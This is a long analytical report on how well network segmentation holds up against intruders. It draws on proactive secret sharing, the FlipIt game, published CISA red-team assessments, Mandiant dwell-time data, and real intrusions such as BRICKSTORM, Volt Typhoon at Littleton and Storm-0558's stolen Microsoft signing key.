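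In a small example of their remedy, the secret is the number 7. A straight line starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step, so its heights at steps one, two and three are 10, 13 and 16. Three servers each store one of these heights. Any two of them determine the line, and therefore its starting height of 7. A single height does not reveal the secret, because a line through one point can start at any height.

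To renew the shares, the servers add a second line that starts at zero and rises by, say, 5 with each step. Their heights become 15, 23 and 31. The combined line still starts at 7, so the secret has not changed. But an intruder who took 10 from the first server last week and 23 from the second this week will draw a line that starts at −3, because the two shares come from different lines.

The real scheme does its arithmetic with remainders, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret, and it uses curves instead of lines when more than two shares are needed. Every server contributes part of the random adjustment, so an intruder who captures one server can't learn all of it. Each server then has to erase its old share, because an intruder who arrived later could still combine old shares that had been kept.

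Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret with a five-year lifetime. Renewing the shares weekly cuts the time an intruder has to capture enough servers from five years to one week. Suppose, in the crossing model, that the intruder needs three shares and takes 60 days on average to capture a server. Without renewal, the probability of collecting all three within a year is 94%, the same as for crossing three boundaries. If the organisation renews the shares and cleans the servers every 30 days, the intruder must capture all three servers within the same 30-day period. The chance of this happening at some point in the year is about 16%, and it falls to about 1% with weekly renewal.

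The intruder in this example is as skilled and patient as before, and breaks into as many servers over the year. But each renewal takes away all the servers gained so far, so the total no longer grows from month to month. An ordinary boundary doesn't take away access an intruder already has, so a password stolen in January still works in December unless somebody changes it.

Renewal has two limits. Herzberg and colleagues assume that defenders can remove a detected intruder from a server, for example by rebooting it with correct software. An intruder who survives the cleaning can read the new share. Herzberg and colleagues also assume that the intruder never holds enough shares at the same time to reconstruct the secret. An intruder who does so even once can keep the secret, because later renewals change only the shares. An intruder who controls a program that combines the shares for ordinary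 use can also obtain the secret and keep it.

Another remedy for a password is to change it. Herzberg and colleagues point out that this is impossible for some information, such as medical records, legal documents or a trade secret like the formula for Coca-Cola. The owner of a stolen recipe can't issue a new one that makes the old one useless. Even changing an encryption key helps only partly, since an intruder who has copied both the old key and the files it protected can still read those copies.

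### FlipIt, and what it means to be in control

How often defenders should renew depends on what renewal costs each side. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game between an attacker and a defender over one resource, such as a password, a machine or a whole network. Either player can take control at any moment by paying for a move. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time they hold the resource, minus what they spent on moves.

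A defender who resets a machine often enough can make a rational attacker give up. Suppose the defender resets it every ten days, and an attack costs as much as twelve days of control is worth. Even an attacker who breaks in straight after every reset holds the machine for only ten days, so each attack loses money. An attacker who doesn't know when the resets happen holds it for five days on average, so an attack that costs just over five days' worth of control is enough to deter them.

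If regular resets are not fast enough to drive the attacker out, an attacker who learns the schedule can move just after each one and keep control nearly all the time. Many organisations used to make staff change passwords every 90 days, so a thief who stole one on the first day could use it for 89 days. A later paper by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, recommends random intervals instead. Against an attacker who learns the time of the last reset, a defender who randomises in one standard way scores about 0.13 if a move requires equal resources from both sides, and 0.75 if it requires four times as many from the attacker. A score of 1 would mean permanent control without using any resources.

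Compartments can make an attack take more effort. Bowers and colleagues suggest splitting sensitive data over several servers so that an attacker who lacks even one gets nothing. This multiplies the effort of an attack by the number of servers, provided that the same login does not open them all. They also recommend virtual machines, simulated computers that staff can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes, because quick resets let the defender retake control more often.

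FlipIt can support the conclusion that a fast enough defender stops even a state only if the state wants lasting control. The game rewards the attacker for every hour in control, and van Dijk and colleagues restrict it to attackers with that aim, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". A defender who controls a file server for 99% of the year still loses it for more than three days, which may be ample time to copy the files. An attacker who wants only that copy will move whenever the copy is worth more than the resources the move takes, however soon the next reset comes. FlipIt is therefore a good guide to limiting standing access, such as an intruder's ability to read each new email, but it offers little reassurance about the theft of something that keeps its value.

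### How well the assumptions hold

Some evidence supports the assumption that an intruder's chance of crossing stays the same from day to day. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* draws on intrusion experiments and divides an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, the attacker seldom succeeds. In the standard phase, the times between successful breaches followed the pattern that a constant chance produces. In the last phase, the attacker has used up the known methods and has to invent new ones, so success becomes rare again. The assumption of a constant chance fits the standard phase well, but it overestimates the chance of crossing when defenders evict a newcomer who is still learning, or when only an invented method will work on the network.

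The same finding means the figures for repeated campaigns are too optimistic, because an intruder who returns has already done much of the learning. They may know the administrators' names and where the files are. Suppose each campaign cuts the average crossing time by a quarter, from 60 days to 45, 34, 25 and then 19. With eviction at 30 days, the chance that at least one of five campaigns succeeds rises from 17% to about 48%. Defenders also learn, because a careful investigation shows them which route the intruder took. If they close it, the next campaign may be slower than the first. The amount of evidence the intruder left behind probably determines which side learns more.

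Stealth slows an intruder's progress but can also delay eviction. Suppose an intruder takes 120 days over each crossing instead of 60 in order to make less noise. If this doubles the average time to eviction, from 120 days to 240, the chance of success stays at 30% because the ratio between the two times is unchanged. The theft takes longer, which helps defenders if the secret has an expiry date. If caution triples the time to eviction, the chance rises to about 42%. But some evictions do not depend on noise, because defenders may rebuild their machines on a schedule or get a warning from another victim. If these keep the average at 120 days, the slow intruder has a 1/2 chance of completing each crossing before eviction, and only about a 13% chance of completing all three.

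An organisation's average time to eviction can also mislead, because it covers clumsy and skilled intruders alike. If three quarters of intruders are clumsy and last an average of ten days, while the skilled quarter last an average of 90, the overall average is 30 days. The simple formula then gives a 4% chance of theft, but the skilled intruders succeed about 22% of the time. Dwell times from past intrusions can mislead in the same way when the adversary is a first-rate intelligence service.

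Incomplete eviction, such as the password reset at the British Library, may be the most damaging departure from the model. If half of all evictions miss a hidden way back in, and defenders are no quicker to find the intruder the next time, the average time to a real eviction doubles. With three boundaries, the chance of theft then rises from 30% to about 51% if that average was 120 days, and from 4% to about 13% if it was 30 days. A failed eviction can do more harm than this because the intruder learns what the defenders can see.

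An intruder on several machines can survive defenders cleaning them one at a time. Carpenter's *Cyber Power Through Propagation Control* treats this as an epidemic. It divides the rate at which a captured machine leads to further captures by the rate at which defenders isolate or repair captured machines, which gives a reproduction number like the one for a disease. The intrusion grows if this number is above one and tends to die out if it is below one. Segmentation lowers the number by slowing new captures, and quicker response lowers it by speeding up isolation and repair. If each captured machine leads to a new capture every 60 days, the reproduction number is 2 when repair takes 120 days and 0.5 when it takes 30.

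Carpenter's model is theoretical and not yet supported by data. In *Farsighted Risk Mitigation of Lateral Movement Using Dynamic Cognitive Honeypots*, Huang and Zhu (2020) found another threshold, for a network that turns idle machines into traps. If the chance of deterring each move is high enough, a target stays safe through an unlimited number of stages of lateral movement. This threshold applies to a particular target, and defenders must deter moves reliably without knowing where the intruder is. Because Carpenter's threshold applies to the network as a whole, an intrusion that is dying out on average may still reach the most important machine before it ends.

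## What have government red teams managed to cross, and what held?

The models in the last two sections relied on assumptions about how fast an intruder crosses boundaries and how soon defenders respond. CISA's red team has observed both on working networks. Between 2023 and 2026, CISA published detailed accounts of four rounds of tests on five unnamed organisations.

A few employees, called trusted agents, know about each test and often choose its targets. The security staff usually don't know. The red team tries to get in, stay hidden and reach systems the organisation considers especially sensitive. In several tests, it later deliberately made its activity easier to detect to see whether anybody would respond.

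### 2022: six sites crossed, two sensitive systems not reached

The first test ran for three months in 2022, at the request of a large critical infrastructure organisation. CISA (2023) reports that firewalls separated the organisation's sites across the United States and divided the network again within each site. The organisation was careful in other ways too. The team found nothing it could easily exploit among more than three million internet addresses. It also obtained the scrambled passwords of 610 service accounts, which programs use to log in, but could not crack any.

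The team got in by email instead. It wrote to seven employees, corresponded with some of them and invited them to an online meeting whose web page delivered a malicious program. Two employees at different sites ran it. The team used one of their workstations to search the organisation's directory and learned that several ordinary employees had administrator rights on a document-sharing server. It then tricked one of those employees with a second round of emails.

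The document server had an unsafe setting that made it keep a login ticket for everyone who connected. The team tricked a domain controller, a machine that runs the central directory, into connecting to the server, then used the controller's ticket to take over the domain. The team could then forge a login for any account at the first site. The forgeries relied on a directory account whose password nobody had changed for over ten years.

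Next the team had to get past the firewalls between sites. These let Microsoft's System Center Configuration Manager, which installs software on Windows machines, connect from a central server to its counterparts at every other site. The team captured that central server, and by the end it had controlled machines at six sites. It had to keep changing its methods, though, partly because the firewall rules differed from place to place.

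One site had a stricter boundary that let only domain controllers connect between its public and private parts. The team moved to the public domain controller, then to the private one, and then to the workstations behind it. The rule worked as intended, but it exempted domain controllers, which an intruder controls after compromising the domain.

The trusted agents had asked the team to reach two sensitive systems. These were in separate networks, and their administrators used workstations with their own firewalls. The team got around those firewalls by taking over the system that manages the organisation's workstations and using it to install a malicious program. This gave the team full control of three machines belonging to people who worked with the two systems.

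While trying to reach the first system, the team found a workstation with an open connection to a bastion host, a guarded machine through which people must pass to reach a protected segment. The team could not use the connection directly, but documents on the workstation listed a range of cloud addresses that the network trusted. The range belonged to a public cloud provider, so the team obtained an address in it, but the attack phase ended before the team could use it to reach the system. At the second system, one login attempt failed for unknown reasons and another required a one-time code. The attack phase ended before the team could try to bypass the code.

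The two inner boundaries delayed the team, but the test ended too soon to tell whether they would have stopped it. CISA calls the plan for the first system "seemingly viable", and a real intruder could have continued the following week. The team also judged that, from the workstations it controlled, it could have used employees' already authenticated connections to reach any machine those employees could access.

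Nobody noticed the team during this time. It then staged 13 events that should have raised an alarm, and ten drew no response. These included sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network and adding new accounts to the group with the widest administrator rights. In the other three, antivirus software deleted a file, four employees reported a fake ransomware attack, and defenders isolated a machine that was copying the directory. In the crossing model, the eviction rate was close to zero.

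The test also found a password change that would barely hinder an intruder who knew the old password. The organisation seems to have required new passwords every 60 days. The team recorded one employee's keystrokes during a change, and only the last character was different.

### 2023: a boundary that lasted until the team had a login

In 2023, CISA's red team attacked a federal agency that had not asked for a test, without warning its defenders. The team imitated a state intelligence service for about five months before telling the defenders, then spent three months helping them improve. CISA published its account in July 2024.

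The team first gained access to a section of the network that ran Solaris, a Unix operating system. A web server there had gone three months without a patch for a known flaw. The team told the trusted agents about the flaw soon after getting in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch.

The Solaris servers had no central directory, but most had the same accounts with the same passwords, so an intruder did not need a separate login for each one. An old backup file contained a weak password that gave access to much of the section. On some servers somebody had changed that password, and the team could not get administrator rights there until it captured the login that a security scanner used to check every server for flaws.

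The team could not get from there into the Windows section because it had no Windows login, despite months of access to sensitive databases and web applications. The network's layout did little to stop the team. CISA found that internal servers could reach almost any other machine in the domain, and the agency's Solaris staff later discovered that several firewalls had been accidentally switched off or misconfigured. Once the team had stolen Windows credentials by another route, it proved that an intruder could cross between the two sections undetected.

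Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the team and the network stayed the same and the main change was that the team now had a login. The result suggests that separate accounts can be a real obstacle even where traffic rules are weak. But the obstacle might not have lasted against a patient intruder. Several Windows service accounts had weak passwords, and CISA thinks an intruder could probably have guessed one eventually or bought a stolen one online.

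The other route began with an email to an employee who regularly dealt with the public. The team then found a file of passwords left by a former employee on an open shared drive. Two of the passwords were more than eight years old and belonged to powerful accounts. The agency had begun to separate its administrators by giving workstation administrators their own jump servers (machines used to log in to other machines), but server and domain administrators sometimes shared one. The team waited on a shared jump server until a domain administrator logged in, then took over that session and gained control of the domain. Schroder and Park's three-tier scheme would have ruled out that shared machine. The agency's most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection, so the team faced no further barrier to reaching them.

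The agency's directory also trusted the directories of several other federal organisations. The team cracked a password at the first partner, but the account lacked the rights to get onto any machine. The team could still use it to look up accounts at a second partner, where it cracked an administrator's password and got onto a machine. CISA notes that audits rarely identify or test such paths, partly because different organisations own the two ends.

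The agency had several chances to notice the red team. A fault in one of the team's programs produced eight gigabytes of continuous traffic in an afternoon, and the monitoring tools did not flag it. Security software quarantined several of the team's programs, including the one in the phishing email, but staff did not always read its alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the Solaris servers without telling the security team. The red team watched them investigate and reinstalled its program elsewhere.

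The agency also kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days. If defenders had discovered the team in the fifth month, much of the record of how it got in would have been gone, and they might have left that entry point open.

### 2024: six address ranges behind one key

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes a test of about three months at another critical infrastructure organisation. The red team emailed 13 employees. One of them ran two malicious files, but a control the team had not known about blocked both. The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and found a web shell, a small program for running commands remotely, on a public web server. The shell was probably left over from an earlier security test.

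The server was in a buffer segment between the internet and the internal network, and it had access to a shared drive with the home folders of hundreds of Linux users. The organisation had relaxed a safety setting on that drive to suit some old systems, so anyone with full control of one connected machine could read every file. The team collected 61 private login keys and a readable password, which let the team into the internal network. Some of the keys belonged to two accounts with full control of hundreds of servers.

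About two weeks after getting in, the team captured a domain controller. A boundary between Linux and Windows sections had held up the 2023 team because that team had no login. This team found a certificate on the same shared drive that let it pose as a Windows server, and the firewalls allowed the traffic it needed.

The red team crossed two boundaries in about two weeks, or roughly one a week, which is far faster than the crossing model's example of 60 days per boundary. If an intruder kept up that pace and defenders took six weeks on average to evict them, the chance of getting through three boundaries would be (6/7)³, or about 63%. To reduce it to 4%, defenders would need to evict the intruder in an average of three and a half days. These figures are for weak boundaries, since CISA found that the organisation had not properly separated the buffer segment or the Windows section.

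The team also captured a server running Ansible Tower, a program that sends instructions to many machines at once. The server held a single administrator key that opened six sensitive systems in six different address ranges, a real case of network segments sharing one login.

Defenders did catch this crossing, because they noticed somebody using the key at odd times and for unusual lengths of time. But the trusted agents confirmed the discovery only a week after the team had sent them screenshots of the six systems, which would have been ample time to copy files. CISA adds that in a real attack the organisation would have had to shut the server down, which would have harmed its business considerably.

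One of the two harder targets that remained was a group of administrators' workstations, which staff used on sensitive networks that the team couldn't reach. The team took over the workstations using the organisation's software-delivery server, then waited for somebody to connect one to another network. It checked on them for several weeks but never received a connection from one on a new network, and it eventually lost access to them all. Either the machines stayed where they were or the other networks blocked them from contacting the team.

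The last target was the internal network that held the industrial-control devices, and the team never found a way in. This is the best result for a network boundary in any of the four accounts, though a path may have existed that the team did not find in three months. The team could also alter data that came from the control devices. CISA (2024) lists a human-machine interface, a dashboard for the control systems, among the machines the team compromised. An intruder who wanted to mislead the people watching those readings might not have needed to reach the devices themselves.

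For several weeks, defenders removed the red team from one machine after another until it had access to only four. The team had to spend time rebuilding its access, which CISA says delayed it in reaching many sensitive systems. Then the red team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders would stand down and only report what they saw, so nobody can know whether they would have removed the team completely. The defenders had started searching because CISA formally warned the organisation about the flaw in its web server, but they left the server running and did not declare an incident for another week.

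### 2026: similar attacks on two organisations

CISA's most recent published red team report, dated 25 August 2026, covers simultaneous tests of two organisations using similar methods. Organization A was in the government services sector, and Organization B was a water utility.

According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the team entered Organization A through a web application that still had its default passwords. It used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address, gained access to four workstations, and got higher privileges through a misconfigured certificate service. It then used passwords and cloud keys stored in plain text to get into three sensitive systems. The team read the security staff's email to see whether anyone suspected it. Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical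 Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) reports that it also recorded keystrokes and took screenshots on the security staff's machines.

Nobody at Organization A detected the team, although its security software had raised alerts. Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) explains that the alerts were low or medium severity and were lost among false alarms, some of them ranked higher. The organisation had several security centres, and staff in one could not see the others' tools. Analysts looked at one real alert, from a software-delivery server, but could not work out who owned the machine and dismissed it.

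At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that security staff isolated their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. In *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, credits this to defenders who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, rather than to a bigger budget.

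Trout's *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes*, a blog post by a company that sells access controls for industrial networks, says the team still copied the directory's records of users, machines and permissions in the few minutes before it lost the workstations. An intruder who returned would have had those records from the start.

The team had lost its footholds, so the test restarted from an assumed breach. Trusted agents ran the team's program on a machine of their choosing, under an account with no administrator rights. The team then found a service account's password in a readable file on a software-delivery server. That account had rights over a domain controller, which let the team take control of the domain.

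The team next targeted the network that controls the water plant. A saved remote-desktop file on an office workstation had a name that showed who could connect to it. The only way in was through a bastion host, which accepted a password the team had found for a file-transfer service and did not require a second proof of identity. Trout quotes CISA as saying the team now had "visibility over the OT network", meaning the control network.

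The team then planted programs on the bastion host. The programs could not connect back to the team because the host had no outbound internet access, and running them raised an alert. Security staff isolated the host, and the team did not enter the control systems. The boundary therefore failed at the login but held at the next step, where defenders responded quickly. An intruder who used the existing login without planting anything might have gone unnoticed for longer.

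The utility's cloud services held up less well. Defenders blocked one captured account, and the team could not log in to any account that required a second proof of identity, but service accounts did not require one. The team also took over an application with excessive permissions and could then read every employee's email from the public internet. Paganini writes that defenders noticed some of this activity, but only after the team had got into the cloud.

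Organization A was fully compromised. At the utility, a real intruder would have lost the first three footholds and had to find another, though several reports count both organisations as fully compromised. The rest of the utility test measured what could happen after an intruder got back in, and an intruder with months to spend probably would. Three catches in a row are weak evidence of a high catch rate. If the utility caught only 70% of such attempts, it would still catch three in a row about a third of the time, and a persistent intruder would need three or four attempts on average. The catches were also not fully independent, because according to Trout the same kind of alert exposed all three.

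| Test | Length of attack | Starting point | What the team crossed | What held | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, critical infrastructure | 3 months | Phishing | Boundaries between six sites, and one that only domain controllers could cross | Two sensitive systems, until time ran out | None before the deliberate noise |
| 2023, federal agency | About 5 months | Unpatched web server, then phishing | All of the Solaris section, the Windows domain, links to a partner | Solaris to Windows, until the team had a Windows login | Scattered signs, no effective response |
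| Published 2024, critical infrastructure | About 3 months | Web shell left on a public server | Buffer segment, Linux to Windows, six sensitive systems | Industrial-control network | After a warning from CISA; team cut to four machines |
| 2026, Organization A | – | Default passwords, then phishing | Windows domain, three sensitive systems, cloud | No boundary reported | None |
| 2026, Organization B | – | Phishing, then an assumed breach | Windows domain, cloud email, login to the bastion host | Control systems, accounts with a second proof of identity | First machines isolated in 2 to 20 minutes |

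### Which boundaries held

The team achieved domain compromise at all five organisations. CISA wrote in 2024 that gaining access to the central directory is not unusual in most of its red-team engagements, including unpublished ones. A boundary that relies on the directory to decide who may cross is therefore likely to fail against a competent intruder, no matter how many firewalls are added.

Microsoft's software-delivery system, System Center Configuration Manager, also appears in all five tests. In 2022 it connected the sites. The 2023 team stole administrators' credentials from it, and the 2024 team used it to reach the administrators' workstations. At Organization A it was the machine with no identifiable owner, and at the water utility it stored the password that led to the domain. The five organisations had different layouts, but each relied on this kind of shared control system and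 did not protect it well enough. Paganini reports that CISA now recommends guarding such systems as closely as domain controllers.

The boundaries that gave the team the most trouble required something it could not get from the systems it had captured. The second sensitive system in 2022 required a one-time code, the utility's cloud required a second proof of identity, and moving between the agency's Solaris and Windows sections required a separate set of accounts. In the 2024 test, the team had no known connection to the industrial-control network. None of these barriers depended on dividing the network into very small segments.

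Some of the same controls failed elsewhere because organisations applied them unevenly. The utility required a second proof of identity from its employees but not from its service accounts or at its bastion host. The federal agency's identity-management system blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials, so the team used accounts that nobody had enrolled in it. All five organisations had exceptions like these, which an intruder with time can look for.

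### How far the evidence goes

The five organisations are a small, non-random sample. Starks notes that published accounts are rare and that organisations volunteer for CISA's tests, although the 2023 agency did not. CISA publishes these accounts to teach lessons, so it may leave out tests in which little happened. The tests can show how certain boundaries fail, but not on what share of networks they fail.

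Several features of the tests make boundaries look stronger than they would be against a state intelligence service. The team had three to five months in the earlier tests, while a real intruder can stay for years. It relied mostly on phishing, known flaws, unsafe settings and exposed passwords. A state can also buy flaws that nobody has patched, tamper with a supplier's software or recruit an employee. Where the team ran out of time at a sensitive system, the test showed only that the boundary held for that long.

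Other features of the exercises make the defence look weaker. In 2024 the defenders stopped just as they were reducing the team to its last few machines. At the water utility, trusted agents gave the team back a foothold it had lost. A red team can also take more risks than a spy, because being discovered doesn't expose its tools or cause a diplomatic incident. However, the red team deliberately made some of the noise that defenders missed, so excessive caution by the intruder does not explain the poor detection in 2022.

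CISA criticised the segmentation at the 2023 agency and the 2024 organisation, so those breaches are weak evidence of how a well-segmented network would have fared. The 2022 organisation is a better test, because it had real boundaries and CISA listed the segmentation of its sensitive systems among its strengths. The red team crossed its outer boundaries through shared control systems but had not crossed the inner ones when the test ended.

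The tests also measured whether the team got in, which a screenshot can prove, but seldom how much data an intruder could have stolen. An intruder with full control of six sensitive systems for a week might have obtained everything on them, or very little if the valuable data was encrypted with a key kept elsewhere.

No test compared the same network with and without its segments. The two organisations from 2026 faced similar attacks, but the accounts attribute their different results to monitoring and to staff with authority to act, and do not compare how finely each network was divided. The before-and-after result at the federal agency in 2023 isolates the effect of a missing login at one boundary. To isolate the effect of segmentation, a team of equal skill would have to attack one network twice, first with the boundaries in force and then without them.

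## What do long real intrusions show?

Some real intruders have stayed in networks for years, far longer than CISA's tests lasted. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that organisations hire to investigate break-ins, regularly publishes figures on dwell time. Its *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired by foreign companies under false identities. Intruders who used a back door named BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days.

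The 14-day figure is a poor guide to patient intruders, partly because ransomware gangs want the victim to notice them eventually. Mandiant found that the attackers informed the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Across all cases, attackers informed the victim 14% of the time, victims found the first evidence on their own 52% of the time, and someone else told them in the remaining third. Spies have no reason to tell their victims, who will therefore probably learn of the intrusion only by finding it themselves or hearing about it from someone else.

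These figures cover only discovered intrusions. Suppose spies enter 100 networks on the same day. After a year, defenders have found 50 of the intrusions, 25 of them within 122 days, and the other 50 spies are still inside. An investigator would report a median time to discovery of 122 days, but the true median for all 100 is about a year, because defenders took that long to find half of them.

For the same reason, the median can rise without defenders getting worse. Mandiant thinks the rise from 11 to 14 days probably reflects the number of espionage and North Korean cases. If investigators became better at finding old espionage cases, those long stays would enter the statistics and raise the median.

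The start of a long intrusion is often uncertain too. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, and Kutscher warns that they therefore cannot see how an intruder got in a year earlier. In such cases, the oldest surviving trace gives only a minimum dwell time.

Mandiant's choice of cases may bias its figures the other way. An organisation that finds an intruder within an hour and wipes one laptop seldom needs an outside investigator, so the median for all discovered intrusions could well be shorter than Mandiant's.

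Even taken at face value, a median of 122 days is a long time for a spy to go undiscovered. If defenders evicted intruders on the day they discovered them, the average stay in the crossing model would be about 176 days. An intruder who needs 60 days on average to cross each boundary would then get through three boundaries about 41% of the time.

### A back door on the boundary device

Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) report in *Another BRICKSTORM* that Mandiant had been investigating the use of BRICKSTORM in the United States since March 2025, most notably at law firms and companies that provide software over the internet. TechRadar's *Under the radar* names the group behind it as UNC5221, which Google suspects of links to China, and gives an average dwell time of 393 days. A few very long stays can raise an average, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the medians of 14 and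 122 days.

The intruders start on network appliances, such as routers and remote-access gateways, which often form the boundary themselves. These machines usually can't run the security software that monitors laptops and servers, and organisations often leave them out of their inventories and central logs. Many can also record the traffic passing through them, and Kutscher points out that an intruder can use this to collect passwords and sensitive data without moving deeper into the network. If the intruder wants data in transit, the segments behind the appliance may offer no protection unless the traffic is encrypted.

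TechRadar reports that in many cases the intruders moved from the appliances to VMware servers, which run many virtual machines on one physical computer, and to vCenter, the program that manages those servers. The virtual machines may belong to different segments with strict rules between them, but they share the management program and often the storage. An intruder who controls this shared layer can copy or alter a virtual machine's disk without logging in to it. Kutscher describes ransomware gangs using the same layer to disable all of a victim's virtual machines at once, and recommends guarding it as strictly as the central directory.

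Assured (2025) reports that the intruders were looking for source code and other intellectual property behind widely used business software. Doug Bienstock of Google told the magazine that they "really take their time to understand the environment". Evicting intruders on day 393 does not reverse the theft of any code they have already copied out.

The intruders were hard to remove in any case. According to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and standard cleaning, and the appliances store so little data that investigators may find almost no evidence of it. Faster patching would have helped less than it might seem, because Kutscher estimates that exploitation of a flaw now begins, on average, seven days before its patch comes out. Wagner and colleagues' simulated attackers were slower, needing about five days to build an exploit after a flaw appeared.

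A dwell time of 393 days undermines one argument for segmentation, that each crossing between segments gives defenders another chance to notice the intruder. That argument assumes defenders are watching where the intruder crosses, but these intruders chose machines that few defenders watch. The dwell time doesn't show how well the victims had segmented their networks.

### Did Volt Typhoon reach Littleton's control network?

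Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments supplies electricity to two small towns in Massachusetts and water to one of them. On a Friday in November 2023, a man who said he was from the FBI called its general manager, Nick Lawler, who suspected a scam. According to the American Public Power Association, the caller said Littleton was one of about 200 infrastructure organisations that Volt Typhoon had broken into. Federal agents arrived the following Monday.

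US agencies link Volt Typhoon to the Chinese government and believe it is preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a future conflict. China denies this. For an intruder with that aim, keeping access is a goal in itself. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* cites an official advisory from February 2024, which reported that the group had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years.

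The usual figure for the intruder's time in Littleton's network, more than 300 days, comes from Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for industrial networks. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports Dragos's finding that the hackers had been inside since February 2023. But even counting from 1 February, at most 289 days passed before the FBI's call. The longer figure may include about another month during which federal investigators left the intruder in place to study its methods.

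Accounts disagree about whether the hackers reached the control network, which runs the utility's equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Volt Typhoon Accessed US OT Network for Nearly a Year* reports that they were in it from February to November. ITPro's *300 days under the radar* reports that they were in the office network. MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, which summarises an article in Dark Reading, credits segmentation with keeping them out of the control network. CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says* reports that investigators caught them before they had operational control.

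Dragos's 2025 case study draws more directly on the evidence than any of these, and it places the hackers' activity "close to" the control network. Dragos had a commercial interest in making the threat look serious, so if it could show that the hackers were inside, it would probably have said so. CBS News interviewed Lawler and the former head of the NSA, and its account agrees with Dragos's. The hackers probably did not gain control of the equipment.

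This doesn't show that segmentation stopped them. The American Public Power Association says one of Littleton's weaknesses was a flat network, where anyone with administrator credentials could reach everything. CBS News reports that the intruder stole logins and posed as an employee. Dragos also lists the mixing of office and control traffic on the same network among the utility's problems before the rebuild. There may therefore have been no clear boundary between the two for the hackers to cross, which would also help explain why the accounts disagree. MITRE's account is the least convincing, because it credits a boundary that seems to have been largely missing if the network was as flat as the association describes.

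The intruders may not have wanted to go further yet. Tim Haugh, the former NSA head, told CBS News that these hackers gain access and then try to lie dormant. They did take something, though, and Dragos told SecurityWeek that they were after operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which would help them decide where to strike later. If the control network did keep them out, it protected the equipment but not the information that would help them attack it.

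The warning came from the FBI, although Littleton had installed Dragos's sensors a month or two earlier. The sensors then helped confirm where the intruder had been. The utility rebuilt its network to isolate its key parts from each other. Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities* reports that the rebuild cost more than $50,000.

Another victim of the same group may be a better example of containment. Fortune (2024) reports Dragos's finding that the hackers broke into the emergency-services network of a large, unnamed American city, apparently to steal geographical data, but did not get into the city's operational network. It is unclear from the account whether a boundary stopped them, they ran out of time or they already had what they wanted.

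Other control networks failed to keep intruders out in 2025. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* summarises Dragos's annual review, in which several state-aligned groups sought out engineers' workstations and copied configuration and alarm files. Many industrial sites have remote-access devices so close to production that an intruder meets little resistance on the way. Dragos (2026) also identified a new group linked to Volt Typhoon's operations. As at Littleton, the vendor has something to sell, but here it claims that intruders got through, and it names the kinds of files they took.

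On eviction, Dragos's review reports that organisations that could see their whole control network contained ransomware there in five days on average, against 42 days across the industry. Organisations that pay for good monitoring probably also have better staff and better boundaries, so monitoring may account for only part of the gap. The figures also cover ransomware, which is much easier to notice than a dormant spy.

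### One key and 22 organisations

Intruders used a stolen signing key to cross much stronger boundaries at Microsoft. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 individual accounts. The fullest independent account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board is a US government body of officials and outside experts. Several of the review's sources assess that Storm-0558 spies for China.

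Microsoft's cloud separates each customer's email from every other customer's, and separates consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, from company and government accounts. When somebody logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The email system checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. Consumer tokens have different signing keys from company and government tokens, so a token signed with a consumer key should not open a government mailbox.

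Storm-0558 had a consumer key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to sign its own tokens. Those tokens should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft had built a shared service that listed the valid keys for both its consumer and enterprise systems, and had not properly updated the software that was supposed to distinguish between the two kinds of key. The enterprise email system therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, which let the group open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

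The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Its targets included the US Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador to China. No boundary limited the loss once the group had the key, but the losses were small compared with what the key could open. Microsoft believes that the group limited itself, weighing what it wanted against the risk of discovery.

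How long the group needed to steal the key is still unknown, although Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it wrote in a blog post that the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the computer fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, and admitted this to the board in November. It didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it.

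The group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network before, between April and August 2021. It had earlier broken into the laptop of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft then bought. Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials without discovering the compromise, and the group used the laptop to log in as the engineer. The purchase in effect let the group cross the boundary between the two companies. The group then looked for documents about Microsoft's identity systems. Microsoft suspects that the 2021 and 2023 intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence. If they are, the group may have held the key for about two years before anybody noticed.

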